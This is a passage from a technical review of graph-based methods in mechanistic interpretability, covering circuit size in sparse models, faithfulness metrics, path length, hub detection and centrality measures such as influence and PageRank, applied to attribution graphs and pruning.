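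Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a fixed level of performance with every other node held at its average activation. They then counted the edges, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and took the geometric mean over the tasks, which limits the effect of one very large circuit. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

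Circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

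The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. A circuit can therefore be small even when its nodes have many connections that it does not use.

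A count of components can also mislead. Connecting 12 nodes takes at least 11 edges, so the string circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, has at least three separate components, yet it works as one mechanism. Gao and colleagues treat writing to a channel of the residual stream and reading from it as separate nodes, and they count only weights as edges. The residual stream carries the value from one node to the other without a weight, so the edge count omits that link.

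Circuit sizes are comparable only when the nodes are of the same kind. By this study's definitions, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges, which would fit inside a single node in a graph of heads and MLP layers. Researchers also disagree about which kind of node gives the sparser description. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than individual neurons in evaluations that included sparsity. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

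### When a small circuit is misleading

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They studied three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. They also measured simplicity by whether they could replace each node's activation with just two values, on and off. This measure could conflict with circuit size, because reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to two values.

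A measure that doesn't depend on circuit size gives some support to their approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in the dense models, had their own explanations.

The size of a circuit is harder to trust because it depends on the search. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly replicated the original result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only two of the sparse models did. But circuit size depended heavily on the choice of ablation. Matching a name to "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes when Drori set all the others to zero, and about 100 when Drori set them to their average activations, as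 Gao and colleagues had done.

Normalisation can also make a circuit look too small. A transformer rescales its activations before the final step that produces the logits. Pruning removes many small contributions, so the total becomes smaller and the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. A few nodes can then affect the logits as much as many nodes did before pruning. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance.

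A more worrying result came from a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for similar performance, so size was somewhat informative. Still, a small circuit that performs well is weak evidence that the full model uses it.

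Drori also tested whether circuits behaved like the model on new prompts. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used to find the circuit always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that did not match the second name. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 found circuits that reached the required performance. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such prompts.

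### Scoring faithfulness at many sizes

A circuit's size also depends on how much performance the researcher requires. Comparing two methods at a single size may favour one by chance, and the result may differ at another size. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by testing each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculating the usual faithfulness score at each.

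They then turn the curve of scores into two numbers. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, the scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the full model's score of 1, so 0 is best.

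The two scores differ when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if it leaves out components that lower the correct logit. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would have a CPR of 1.2, which looks excellent, but a CMD of 0.2, because CMD counts the extra performance as a failure to match the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used both scores, recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour.

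In that second role, CMD can penalize a method for a correct result. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may correctly identify components with strong negative effects and include them because of their large absolute scores, which lowers performance and worsens the method's CMD.

Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count to compare circuits made of different parts. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a component counts as a proportional share of them. In GPT-2 small, for example, a component's output has 768 coordinates. If a circuit uses 96 of them, or one eighth, from a component with ten outgoing edges, that adds 1.25 edges to the count. Circuits built from whole components did poorly, probably because each component adds so many edges.

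Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models in the benchmark. The method with the best average results estimates effects from derivatives at several points between the original and corrupted inputs. Its CMD was 0.03 for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task and 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions.

The random scores show how heavily CMD depends on very large circuits. A method with a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to half the edges and 1 for the full model would score about 0.75, almost exactly what random circuits score on GPT-2 small. The benchmark joins its measured points with straight lines, so the area is 0.499 up to the halfway point and 0.25 after it.

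Researchers often report circuits with less than 5% of the edges, but these cover only a twentieth of the scale. A method that failed completely at 5% and below but succeeded perfectly from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07, a tenth of the random score. Judging whether a method finds good small circuits therefore requires looking at the individual points on the curve as well as the area.

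### Path length and cut-offs

In the complete graph of a transformer, the length of the shortest path carries almost no information. The residual stream puts every component one step from the output. Longer shortest paths appear only when a researcher removes weak edges. The example graph, which starts with fewer edges, shows how much the cut-off can matter:

| Cut-off | Edges | Components | Connected pairs | Mean shortest path | Diameter | Longest path |
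|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 11 | 15/11 = 1.36 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 19/11 = 1.73 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 11/7 = 1.57 | 3 | 3 |

Dropping the edges below 0.35 removes the direct edges from C and D to the output (O). The mean shortest path rises because some pairs now connect only through E. The longest paths, such as A to C to E to O, have three edges before and after the change. The diameter still rises from 2 to 3 because it is the length of the longest shortest path, and A could previously reach O in two steps.

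A cut-off of 0.45 also removes the edge from C to E and splits the graph in two, with A and C on one side and the other four nodes on the other. The mean path length now falls, although no path has become shorter, because four pairs no longer have a path between them and drop out of the average. One solution is to use global efficiency, which averages the reciprocals of the path lengths and counts a pair with no path as zero. Over the 13 possible pairs, global efficiency falls from 0.69 to 0.59 to 0.41.

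The components in the table are weakly connected, meaning that a path between two nodes may ignore the direction of the edges. Strongly connected components need a directed path both ways between every pair of nodes. No two nodes have such paths in a graph without directed cycles, so each node would be its own component.

Many graph libraries treat a weight as a distance, so a route over weak edges looks short. In an attribution graph a large weight means a strong connection, so the researcher has to convert it into a short distance first, and the choice of conversion affects the comparison between routes. The example has two routes from B to O, one through D with weights of 1.0 and 0.3, and one through D and E with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. If distance is 1/weight, the routes have lengths of 4.3 and 4.7, so the first is shorter. If distance is the negative logarithm of the weight, both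 have a length of 1.2, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the weights, and both products are 0.3.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much of the tokens' influence on the output travels over paths of up to a given length, rather than choosing a single path. They use the same powers of the weight matrix as for influence. In the example, half the influence takes two steps and half takes three, so the average path length weighted by influence is 2.5. Weak direct edges have little effect on this average, so it remains informative even when the graph is nearly complete.

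### Why cross-layer transcoders shorten paths

The type of transcoder can change path length even more than the cut-off does in the example. For the same underlying model, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. They give these averages alongside a pair of graphs for one prompt, an analogy about capital cities. They treat path length as a measure of a graph's simplicity because shorter chains have fewer links to interpret.

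Much of the difference comes from amplification. After a feature for some concept becomes active, later MLP layers often strengthen that concept. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each layer that does this, so the graph contains a chain of very similar features. A cross-layer feature also writes to later layers, so one node can replace the chain.

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is an extreme example. Its per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph collapses them all into features at layer 1. The path shows one concept growing stronger, but a reader who took path length as a count of reasoning steps would see seven steps in the per-layer graph and none in the cross-layer graph.

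Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break the path. But it can also hide part of the model's computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement, so it misrepresents the mechanism if the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

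*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more serious version of the problem in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step circuits while still matching the model's behaviour. For instance, if a model first computes whether two inputs are both on and then combines the result with a third, a transcoder feature that detects all three inputs at once could produce the same output without the intermediate step. We can't infer from a toy model how often this happens in language models, but the result means that a short path is poor evidence of a one-step computation.

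Reconstruction errors may also lower the measured average path length. The calculation counts only influence that starts at a token, and long paths lose a larger share of their influence to errors, so they get too little weight. This could affect per-layer graphs more, since a larger share of their influence tends to start at error nodes.

A computation that relies mainly on attention may also have a short path, because attention heads are not nodes in these graphs.

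### Degree and hubs in a single-cell model

In the example graph, C, D, E and O all have a total degree of 3 but quite different positions. O only receives edges, while C and D send more than they receive. No feature is a bottleneck, since C and D can both reach the output without going through E. The 0.35 cut-off makes E a bottleneck, because every path to the output then runs through it, and E is the only node that still has a degree of 3.

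The largest count of degrees in recent circuit research comes from *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026). The paper studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity data from roughly 100 million individual cells. For each of the 4,065 sufficiently active features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 5, Kendiukhov set the feature's activation to zero in 20 cells and measured the change in every feature at layers 6, 11 and 17. A change counted as an edge if it was consistent and larger than half a standard deviation.

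The result was 1,393,850 edges, with a mean of 343 per feature and a median of 284. Of the 4,065 features, 72 had more than 1,000 edges, and the maximum was 2,138. Kendiukhov suggests that these hubs are bottlenecks through which information must flow. Their degree doesn't establish that, because it only counts how many later features change, and information may have other routes. The graph also doesn't show what feeds into the hubs, because all its edges start at layer 5.

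The hubs also account for a fairly small share of the connections. The paper lists the exact degrees of the top 20 features, and the other 52 hubs have between 1,000 and 1,327 edges each. Together, the 72 hubs make up 1.8% of the features and have 6% to 7% of all edges.

An earlier and more selective study of the same model gave a very different picture of the typical degree. It traced 30 features at layer 5, chosen from those with the clearest biological labels, and found an average of 1,737 edges. In the later study, a feature with that many edges would have ranked seventh out of 4,065. It would be easy to conclude that researchers had happened to pick the hubs, but the two studies also used different settings:

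| | Selective tracing | Exhaustive tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Edges per feature and layer | 145 | 114 |

Dividing by the number of layers, as in the last row, reduces the fivefold difference to about 27%. This is only a rough correction, because effects weaken with distance. In the exhaustive study, layer 6 received 50% of the edges and layer 17 received 18%.

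The number of cells may explain part of what remains. Kendiukhov notes that using only 20 cells makes small effects harder to detect, which would lower the count. But noisy estimates can raise the count by pushing effects over a fixed cut-off by chance. Retracing the same 30 features with the exhaustive study's settings would show how much the choice of features mattered.

He also warns that selecting features by their labels can miss important ones, since 8 of the top 20 hubs had no biological label. The warning is reasonable, but the hubs were no more likely than other features to lack a label. About 46% of all features had none, so a random group of 20 would contain about nine unlabeled features.

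### Heavy tails and scale-free networks

Kendiukhov calls the distribution of degrees heavy-tailed and compares it to a scale-free network, but he does not fit a power law. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to

k^(−α),

at least for high degrees, with α often between 2 and 3. Doubling the degree then divides the share by the same factor everywhere. With α = 2.5, nodes with 200 edges are 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 100, and nodes with 2,000 edges are 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 1,000. The name "scale-free" comes from this property.

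Saying that a distribution has a heavy tail is a weaker claim than saying it follows a power law. It means that very high values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution. Power laws have heavy tails, but so do other distributions, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution can arise when many independent factors multiply together, with no special role for hubs.

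Even the weaker claim, that the distribution is heavy-tailed, is uncertain here. An exponential distribution with the same average of 343 edges would put about 220 of the 4,065 features above 1,000 edges, but the study found only 72. The distribution is clearly skewed, since some features have several times the average number of edges. The average alone can't show whether it is heavy-tailed, because that depends on how quickly the number of features falls off at the highest edge counts.

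Researchers sometimes plot both degree and frequency on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line, because a power law produces one. Many other distributions look nearly straight over a short range, however. A proper test has four steps:

1. Estimate α from the nodes above some minimum degree. With n such nodes, a common approximation is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(k/k_min), where the sum runs over their degrees. For three nodes with degrees of 10, 20 and 40 and a minimum of 10, this gives 1 + 3/2.08 = 2.44.
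2. Try different minimum degrees and keep the one for which the fitted curve comes closest to the data, judged by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. If the real data have a larger gap than nearly all of the artificial sets, reject the power law.
4. Compare the fit with alternatives such as the exponential and log-normal, using the probability that each gives to the observed degrees. A power law may survive the third step and still fit no better than they do.

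The published numbers are too few for the full test, but they do allow a rough comparison. The following table extends a power law and an exponential curve from the same two counts, the 759 features with more than 500 edges and the 72 with more than 1,000:

| Edges | Features found | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 759 | 759 | 759 |
| More than 1,000 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
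| More than 1,500 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| More than 1,900 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The power law predicts too many features at the highest degrees, and the exponential predicts too few. The power law's α of 4.4 is also well above the usual range. The last two rows contain so few features that neither curve is clearly right, and a log-normal could fall between them. The comparison starts at 500 edges and the highest degree is only about four times that, which is a very short range for identifying a power law.

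The label matters because people expect scale-free networks to survive the loss of random nodes but break down when they lose their hubs. Kendiukhov suggests that Geneformer may be fragile in this way. He removed features in groups of three, chosen by biological pathway rather than by degree. A direct test would remove the 72 hubs together and compare the damage with that from removing 72 ordinary features that are active as often and as strongly.

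## Ranking nodes by centrality

A node's degree counts only its immediate neighbours, so it can't show whether a feature with few edges lies on most of the routes to the output. Centrality measures rank nodes by their position in the graph, and most of them depend on more than the immediate neighbours. *Bringing Order to Network Centrality Measures* (Exarchakos, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of more than 400 such measures. Only a few are common in work on neural networks, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about how a signal travels.

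### Common measures and the flow they assume

In these formulas, a(i,j) is the weight of the edge from node j to node i, or 1 if the graph is unweighted, and N is the number of nodes.

| Measure | Score | Assumed flow |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree | k(i) = Σ a(i,j), summed over j | A single step |
| Betweenness | b(v) = Σ σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t), summed over pairs s, t other than v | Shortest paths only |
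| Eigenvector centrality | x(i) = (1/λ) Σ a(i,j) x(j) | Endless walks along all edges |
| Katz centrality | x(i) = α Σ a(i,j) x(j) + 1 | Walks of every length, with each step multiplied by α |
| PageRank | p(i) = γ Σ a(i,j) p(j) / d(j) + (1 − γ)/N | A random walker who sometimes jumps to any node |

Out-degree is the same sum over the edges that leave a node. In the betweenness formula, σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s,t,v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. In eigenvector centrality, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, and it sets the scale of the scores. Both eigenvector and Katz centrality give a node a high score if high-scoring nodes point to it, but Katz also gives every node a starting score of 1.

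PageRank began as Google's method for ranking web pages. A walker on page j follows one of the page's d(j) outgoing links with probability γ, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. In a weighted graph, d(j) is the total weight of the outgoing edges.

In a transformer, a feature writes its output to the residual stream, and every later component can read all of it, whereas this walker has to choose one link. The output also has no set destination, so it doesn't follow a shortest path. Katz centrality is the closest match to how these signals move, because it lets a signal travel along all edges at once.

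### Betweenness on the example graph

Betweenness seems a natural way to find bottlenecks, but its results depend heavily on how the researcher defines distance. The example graph gives three different answers for E, the "say Austin" feature:

| Version | C, "say a capital" | D, "Texas" | E, "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edges, unweighted | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All edges, distance = 1/weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
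| Edges below 0.35 removed, unweighted | 2 | 2 | 4 |

C scores 2 in the first version because it lies on the shortest paths from A to E and from A to O. D scores 2 because it lies on the corresponding paths from B. E supplies half of O's direct input but scores 0, because C and D also have direct edges to O. Those edges are weaker, but when weights are ignored, the path through E is always one step longer.

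With 1/weight as the distance, the path from C to O through E has a length of 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, while the direct edge has a length of 5. The shortest paths from A and C to O therefore run through E, which gives E a score of 2. D's direct edge to O is still shorter than its path through E (3.3 against 3.7). With the negative logarithm of the weight as the distance, E also scores 2. The two routes from C to O are equally long, as are the two from D, so E gets half a point for each of the four nodes that can reach O through it. A small rounding error could break these ties and change the score.

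E scores highest in the last version because the 0.35 cut-off makes it a bottleneck, although nothing about the model has changed.

### Influence as a sum over paths

Influence, which adds up a node's effects on the output over all paths, is a version of Katz centrality with α = 1. It is computed backwards from the output nodes, the only nodes with a starting score. In a graph with cycles, α has to stay below 1/λ or the sum grows without limit. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so the sum stays finite at α = 1, and paths aren't given less weight for being longer.

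The choice of α can change the ranking. If every step multiplies the contribution by α, D scores 0.3α + 0.3α² and E scores 0.5α, so D ranks above E only when α is greater than two-thirds. A smaller α is hard to justify here, because the weights already describe how much of each contribution arrives.

Influence suits an attribution graph because the edges are linear contributions, all of which count towards the output. A measure that keeps only the shortest path leaves out part of the calculation. Researchers can also use influence to look for bottlenecks, which is why people turn to betweenness. In the example, all influence starts at the two tokens, and D's score of 0.6 means that 60% of it passes through D on its way to the output. A bottleneck would have a score close to 1. In a real graph, some influence starts at error nodes, so the researcher first has to multiply a feature's influence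 by the share of its own input that comes from tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence as a ranking on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Influence was the best predictor of the size of the change, followed by the weight of a feature's direct edge to the output, and then by the feature's activation. The researchers also compared the influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of ablating it, and the average rank correlation was 0.72. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to real effects, at least for interventions that hold the outputs of nearby MLP layers fixed. The test did not include betweenness or PageRank.

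### Eigenvector centrality and PageRank without cycles

Ordinary eigenvector centrality can't rank the nodes of a graph without cycles. Programs usually calculate it by giving every node a score of 1, then repeatedly replacing each node's score with the weighted sum of the scores of the nodes that point to it. In the example, A and B drop to 0 at the first step because nothing points to them, C and D at the second, E at the third and O at the fourth. The adjacency matrix of a graph without cycles has only zero eigenvalues, so no positive λ exists.

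Some programs add each node's old score to the new one at every step to help the calculation converge. These programs return scores, but the scores shift towards the end of the longest path. Ignoring the direction of the edges also avoids the problem, but it adds walks from E back to C, which the model does not allow.

PageRank still works, because the random jumps keep returning the walker to the start of the graph. But the walker keeps moving forward between jumps, so scores gather towards the output. Reversing the edges makes them gather towards the tokens. The following scores use the weights, a γ of 0.85 and the common rule that a walker with no outgoing edge jumps to a random node:

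| Node | Edges forward | Edges reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, token "capital" | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| B, token "Dallas" | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| C, "say a capital" | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| D, "Texas" | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| E, "say Austin" | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| O, output "Austin" | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites, so a PageRank score means little unless the researcher states the direction. Most of the difference between nodes comes from their layer, which a reader could see without calculating anything.

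Edge direction also changes how PageRank uses the weights. PageRank divides a node's score among its outgoing edges in proportion to their weights, so in the forward graph C and D each pass two-thirds of their score to E and one-third to O. C and D end up with equal scores, although D contributes one and a half times as much as C to both targets. In the reversed graph, PageRank divides a node's score among its original inputs according to their share of its total input, as in the calculation of influence.

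If the walker in the reversed graph always jumps back to O instead of to a random node, PageRank becomes a damped form of influence. With O's score set to 1, D scores 0.47, E 0.43, B 0.40, C 0.31 and A 0.27. Raising γ to 1 gives the ordinary influence scores. This version of PageRank is reasonable for attribution graphs, but most software doesn't use it by default.

### What absolute values hide

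Most influence and PageRank scores use absolute values, so they make an inhibiting feature look like a promoting one and hide paths that cancel each other out.

Suppose the direct edge from D to O had a weight of −0.3 instead of 0.3. The path from D through E would still contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the two effects would cancel. If E responds in proportion to its input, removing "Texas" would leave the score for "Austin" unchanged. But D would keep its influence of 0.6 and still rank first among the features.

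One remedy is to divide by the total of the absolute weights as before but keep the signs when summing over paths. D's net effect is then 0, which would suggest that D does nothing when it has two opposite effects, so it makes sense to report the unsigned effect as well. A large gap between the two numbers shows that a feature's effects cancel.

### Ranking neurons and heads for pruning

Some researchers use centrality to choose which parts of a model to remove to make it smaller and faster. This pruning also tests the ranking, because removing low-ranked parts should do little damage. But the result is informative only if the ranking beats simple alternatives.

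Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner (2024), in *LLM-Rank*, applied PageRank to the weight graphs of four small image classifiers with 2 to 12 layers. Their score for a neuron combines the scores of the neurons that feed it, weighted by the absolute size of the connections, with the neuron's own activation on sample data. They removed between 10% and 50% of the neurons in each layer and measured how much of the original accuracy remained, on average over the four models:

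| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank with activations | 91.7% | 66.3% | 45.0% |
| Activation size | 88.4% | 65.3% | 44.4% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 90.3% | 64.0% | 41.3% |
| Random | 85.4% | 53.9% | 32.9% |

PageRank clearly beat random removal. Comparing it with activation size is more useful, because activation size is already part of the score. Adding the graph improved retained accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points over all five levels. In the three-layer model, however, activation size alone did better at every level, though only slightly at 10%. The sum of a neuron's absolute weights, a weighted form of degree, retained about 2.4 points less accuracy than PageRank on average.

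The ranking also has the rescaling problem of weight graphs. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights raises its rank, even if halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect on the network. The rank rises because the neuron has a larger activation and gets a larger share of the score that each earlier neuron passes on.

For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues linked the MLP layers into a single chain and left attention out of the graph. They pruned a LLaMA-type model with 3 billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. The full model scored 53.3%. With 10% of the model removed, their method scored 43.7%, compared with 36.0% for SliceGPT, an established pruning method, and 32.3% for ranking by weights. With 20% or more removed, all three scored close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing, so those comparisons are weak evidence. They also didn't test activation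 size on the language model, though it was the strongest baseline in the smaller models.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, ranked attention heads by how their edges spread across communities, which are groups of heads with strong edges among themselves. Two heads have an edge if their query activations vary together across questions. For each head, the researchers calculated a core score, the share of its edge weight that stays inside its own community, and a bridge score,

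bridge(i) = 1 − Σ (s(i,k) / s(i))²,

where s(i,k) is the weight of the head's edges to community k and s(i) is the total. A head with all its edges in one community scores 0, and one with edges spread evenly over four scores 0.75.

Huang and colleagues found that the most important heads in Llama-3.2-3B tended to have low bridge scores, meaning they connected communities less. They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the model's errors were to a small change in the head's output. Among the most important quarter of heads, 89.3% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. People often expect the opposite, because nodes that connect many communities could combine information from different parts of a network.

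Important heads were also more likely to have a core score above the median: 49.4% did, compared with 23.8% of other heads. These figures are puzzling because together they imply that only about 30% of all heads scored above the median. The share should be close to half unless many heads have exactly the same score.

The researchers then removed fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores, and from layers containing many such heads. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their method had lower perplexity than the alternatives in all six models they tested, but the separate results for Qwen3 8B, with 70% of weights removed, complicate the explanation. Wanda and SparseGPT are existing methods for choosing weights within each part of the model, and FARMS and ATP are methods for dividing the removals among layers:

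| How the removals were divided | Perplexity with Wanda | Perplexity with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 71.1 | 30.1 |
| FARMS | 65.5 | 25.1 |
| ATP | 57.3 | 28.9 |
| Layer scores only | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| Head scores only | 97.6 | 40.1 |
| Layer and head scores | 52.6 | 20.1 |

Removing heads by their scores alone did more damage than dividing the removals equally. The head scores helped only when layer scores had already set how much to remove from each layer. This suggests that head scores can help choose among heads in the same layer but rank heads poorly across the whole model. Comparing them with a ranking by degree, or by the importance estimate itself, would show whether the communities add anything.

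### Finding hubs

Other studies look for a small set of central nodes and examine what they do. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built correlation graphs of the coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which they call neurons. Two neurons have a strong edge if their activations rise and fall together from token to token. The researchers averaged the graphs over a large set of web texts for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 neurons with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of them were also hubs in every individual text.

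The team then set the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero and tested five models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the neurons with the highest activations, a much stronger baseline, lowered it by at least 20%, but always by less than zeroing the hubs did.

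Degree in these graphs therefore identifies neurons that matter, and activation size doesn't fully explain this. Why these neurons matter is less clear. The drop in scores grew with model size, but larger models start with higher scores, so the same pattern would appear if every model fell to chance. A neuron can also have a high degree without sending anything to other neurons, because it tracks something that affects many of them, such as position in the text.

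Another difficulty is that setting activations to zero can cause harm unrelated to a unit's importance, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns. The paper argues that earlier evidence for a "language network" in language models could have come from removing outlier neurons, whose values are unusually large. Setting a neuron to zero is a drastic change if its value is normally far from zero, so replacing the hubs' activations with their averages would be a fairer test.

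Zheng and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the neurons with the lowest degree from one middle layer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored over 51% on MMLU after they removed a quarter of the layer's neurons this way, compared with 30% when they used Wanda to choose which neurons to remove. They present this as a proof of concept rather than a competitive pruning method.

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs instead of correlations. Dai and colleagues built graphs for the tokens in a model's written reasoning and combined the graphs across questions, with one node for each combination of token and layer. The nodes with the highest in-degree usually represented a space, a full stop or the word "the". Dai and colleagues interpret a high in-degree as a sign that the model is merging information there. But these tokens are also very common, and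 each node collects edges from every occurrence of its token. Dividing in-degree by the token's number of occurrences would help separate the two explanations.

Dai and colleagues looked for the tokens that start a new step of reasoning by reversing the edges into the output nodes and then ranking the nodes by PageRank. With those edges reversed, scores flow into the middle of the graph from both ends. In the example graph, this version ranks E first with a score of 0.41, followed by D at 0.17. The reversal may partly explain why their top nodes tended to be in late layers.

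They tested the ranking by setting the activations of one node at a time to zero and having another language model judge whether the answer had changed:

| Model | Top 10 nodes: answers changed | Nodes 11–20: answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% |

Muting the top ten nodes had more effect than muting random nodes in all three models, but a single node can dominate the average. In Llama-8B, muting the space token in the last layer changed 84% of answers. Without the strongest node in each group, both groups average about 22% in this model. In the two Qwen models, the top ten still had more effect after the same correction. But muting a common token changes the model at many more positions than muting a rare one, so a fair baseline would use random nodes whose tokens occur as often as those of the top ten.

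A node that appears in many circuits may also have a less interesting function than its frequency suggests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three attention heads that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it studied in Llama-3.2-3B. One behaved as an attention sink, meaning that it put most of its attention on a token with little relevant content, typically the first one. Someone who looked only at how many circuits contained this head could easily mistake it for a hub for general reasoning.

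### Choosing a measure

The choice should follow from the question, and each measure has a cheaper one that it ought to beat:

| Question | Suitable measure | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Which features contribute most to this output? | Influence | Activation, direct edge to the output |
| How much of the tokens' contribution passes through this feature? | Influence times the share of the feature's input that comes from tokens | Influence alone |
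| Does this feature combine many inputs? | Effective number of inputs | In-degree |
| How widely does this feature affect later ones? | Katz centrality over outgoing edges | Out-degree |
| Which neurons can the model do without? | Measured damage after removal | Activation, size of weights |

Betweenness is suitable only when the shortest path matters, which is rare in a transformer. PageRank may still be useful as one of several inputs to a statistical model when prediction matters more than what each score means, as in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026).

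Two measures with different formulas may produce nearly the same ranking. Exarchakos and colleagues check this by counting how many top nodes two rankings share. In citation, patent and web networks, Katz centrality and in-degree gave almost identical rankings, while PageRank differed somewhat from both. Changing γ hardly affected PageRank in an artificial network of 100,000 nodes.

These results may not carry over to attribution graphs. Large networks with cycles often require a small α, which makes Katz centrality resemble degree because paths longer than one step add little to the score. Influence uses an α of 1, and attribution weights can vary widely, so long paths and strong edges are more likely to change the ranking.

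The same check is easy to run on an attribution graph by comparing the top ten nodes by influence with the top ten by activation. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top tens would share 0.5 nodes on average in a graph of 200 nodes. If they share nine, taking paths into account has added very little to the ranking.

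## Communities, motifs and small-world structure against random graphs

Centrality scores rank single nodes, while other measures describe whether the whole graph divides into communities, which small wiring patterns it repeats, and whether it combines tightly knit neighbourhoods with short paths. Random graphs also have some of this structure, and a search for the best way to group nodes will find a grouping even when the edges are random. Researchers therefore compare the real graph with a null model, a set of randomised graphs that keep some of its properties.

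### Null models

A measure can differ from one null model and match another, so the choice determines what a difference means:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference from it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | Number of nodes and edges | The edges follow some pattern, possibly just unequal degrees |
| Degree-preserving swaps | Also each node's in-degree and out-degree | A pattern beyond degrees, possibly just the order of the layers |
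| Swaps that respect layers | Also the number of edges between each pair of layers | A pattern that neither degrees nor layers explain |
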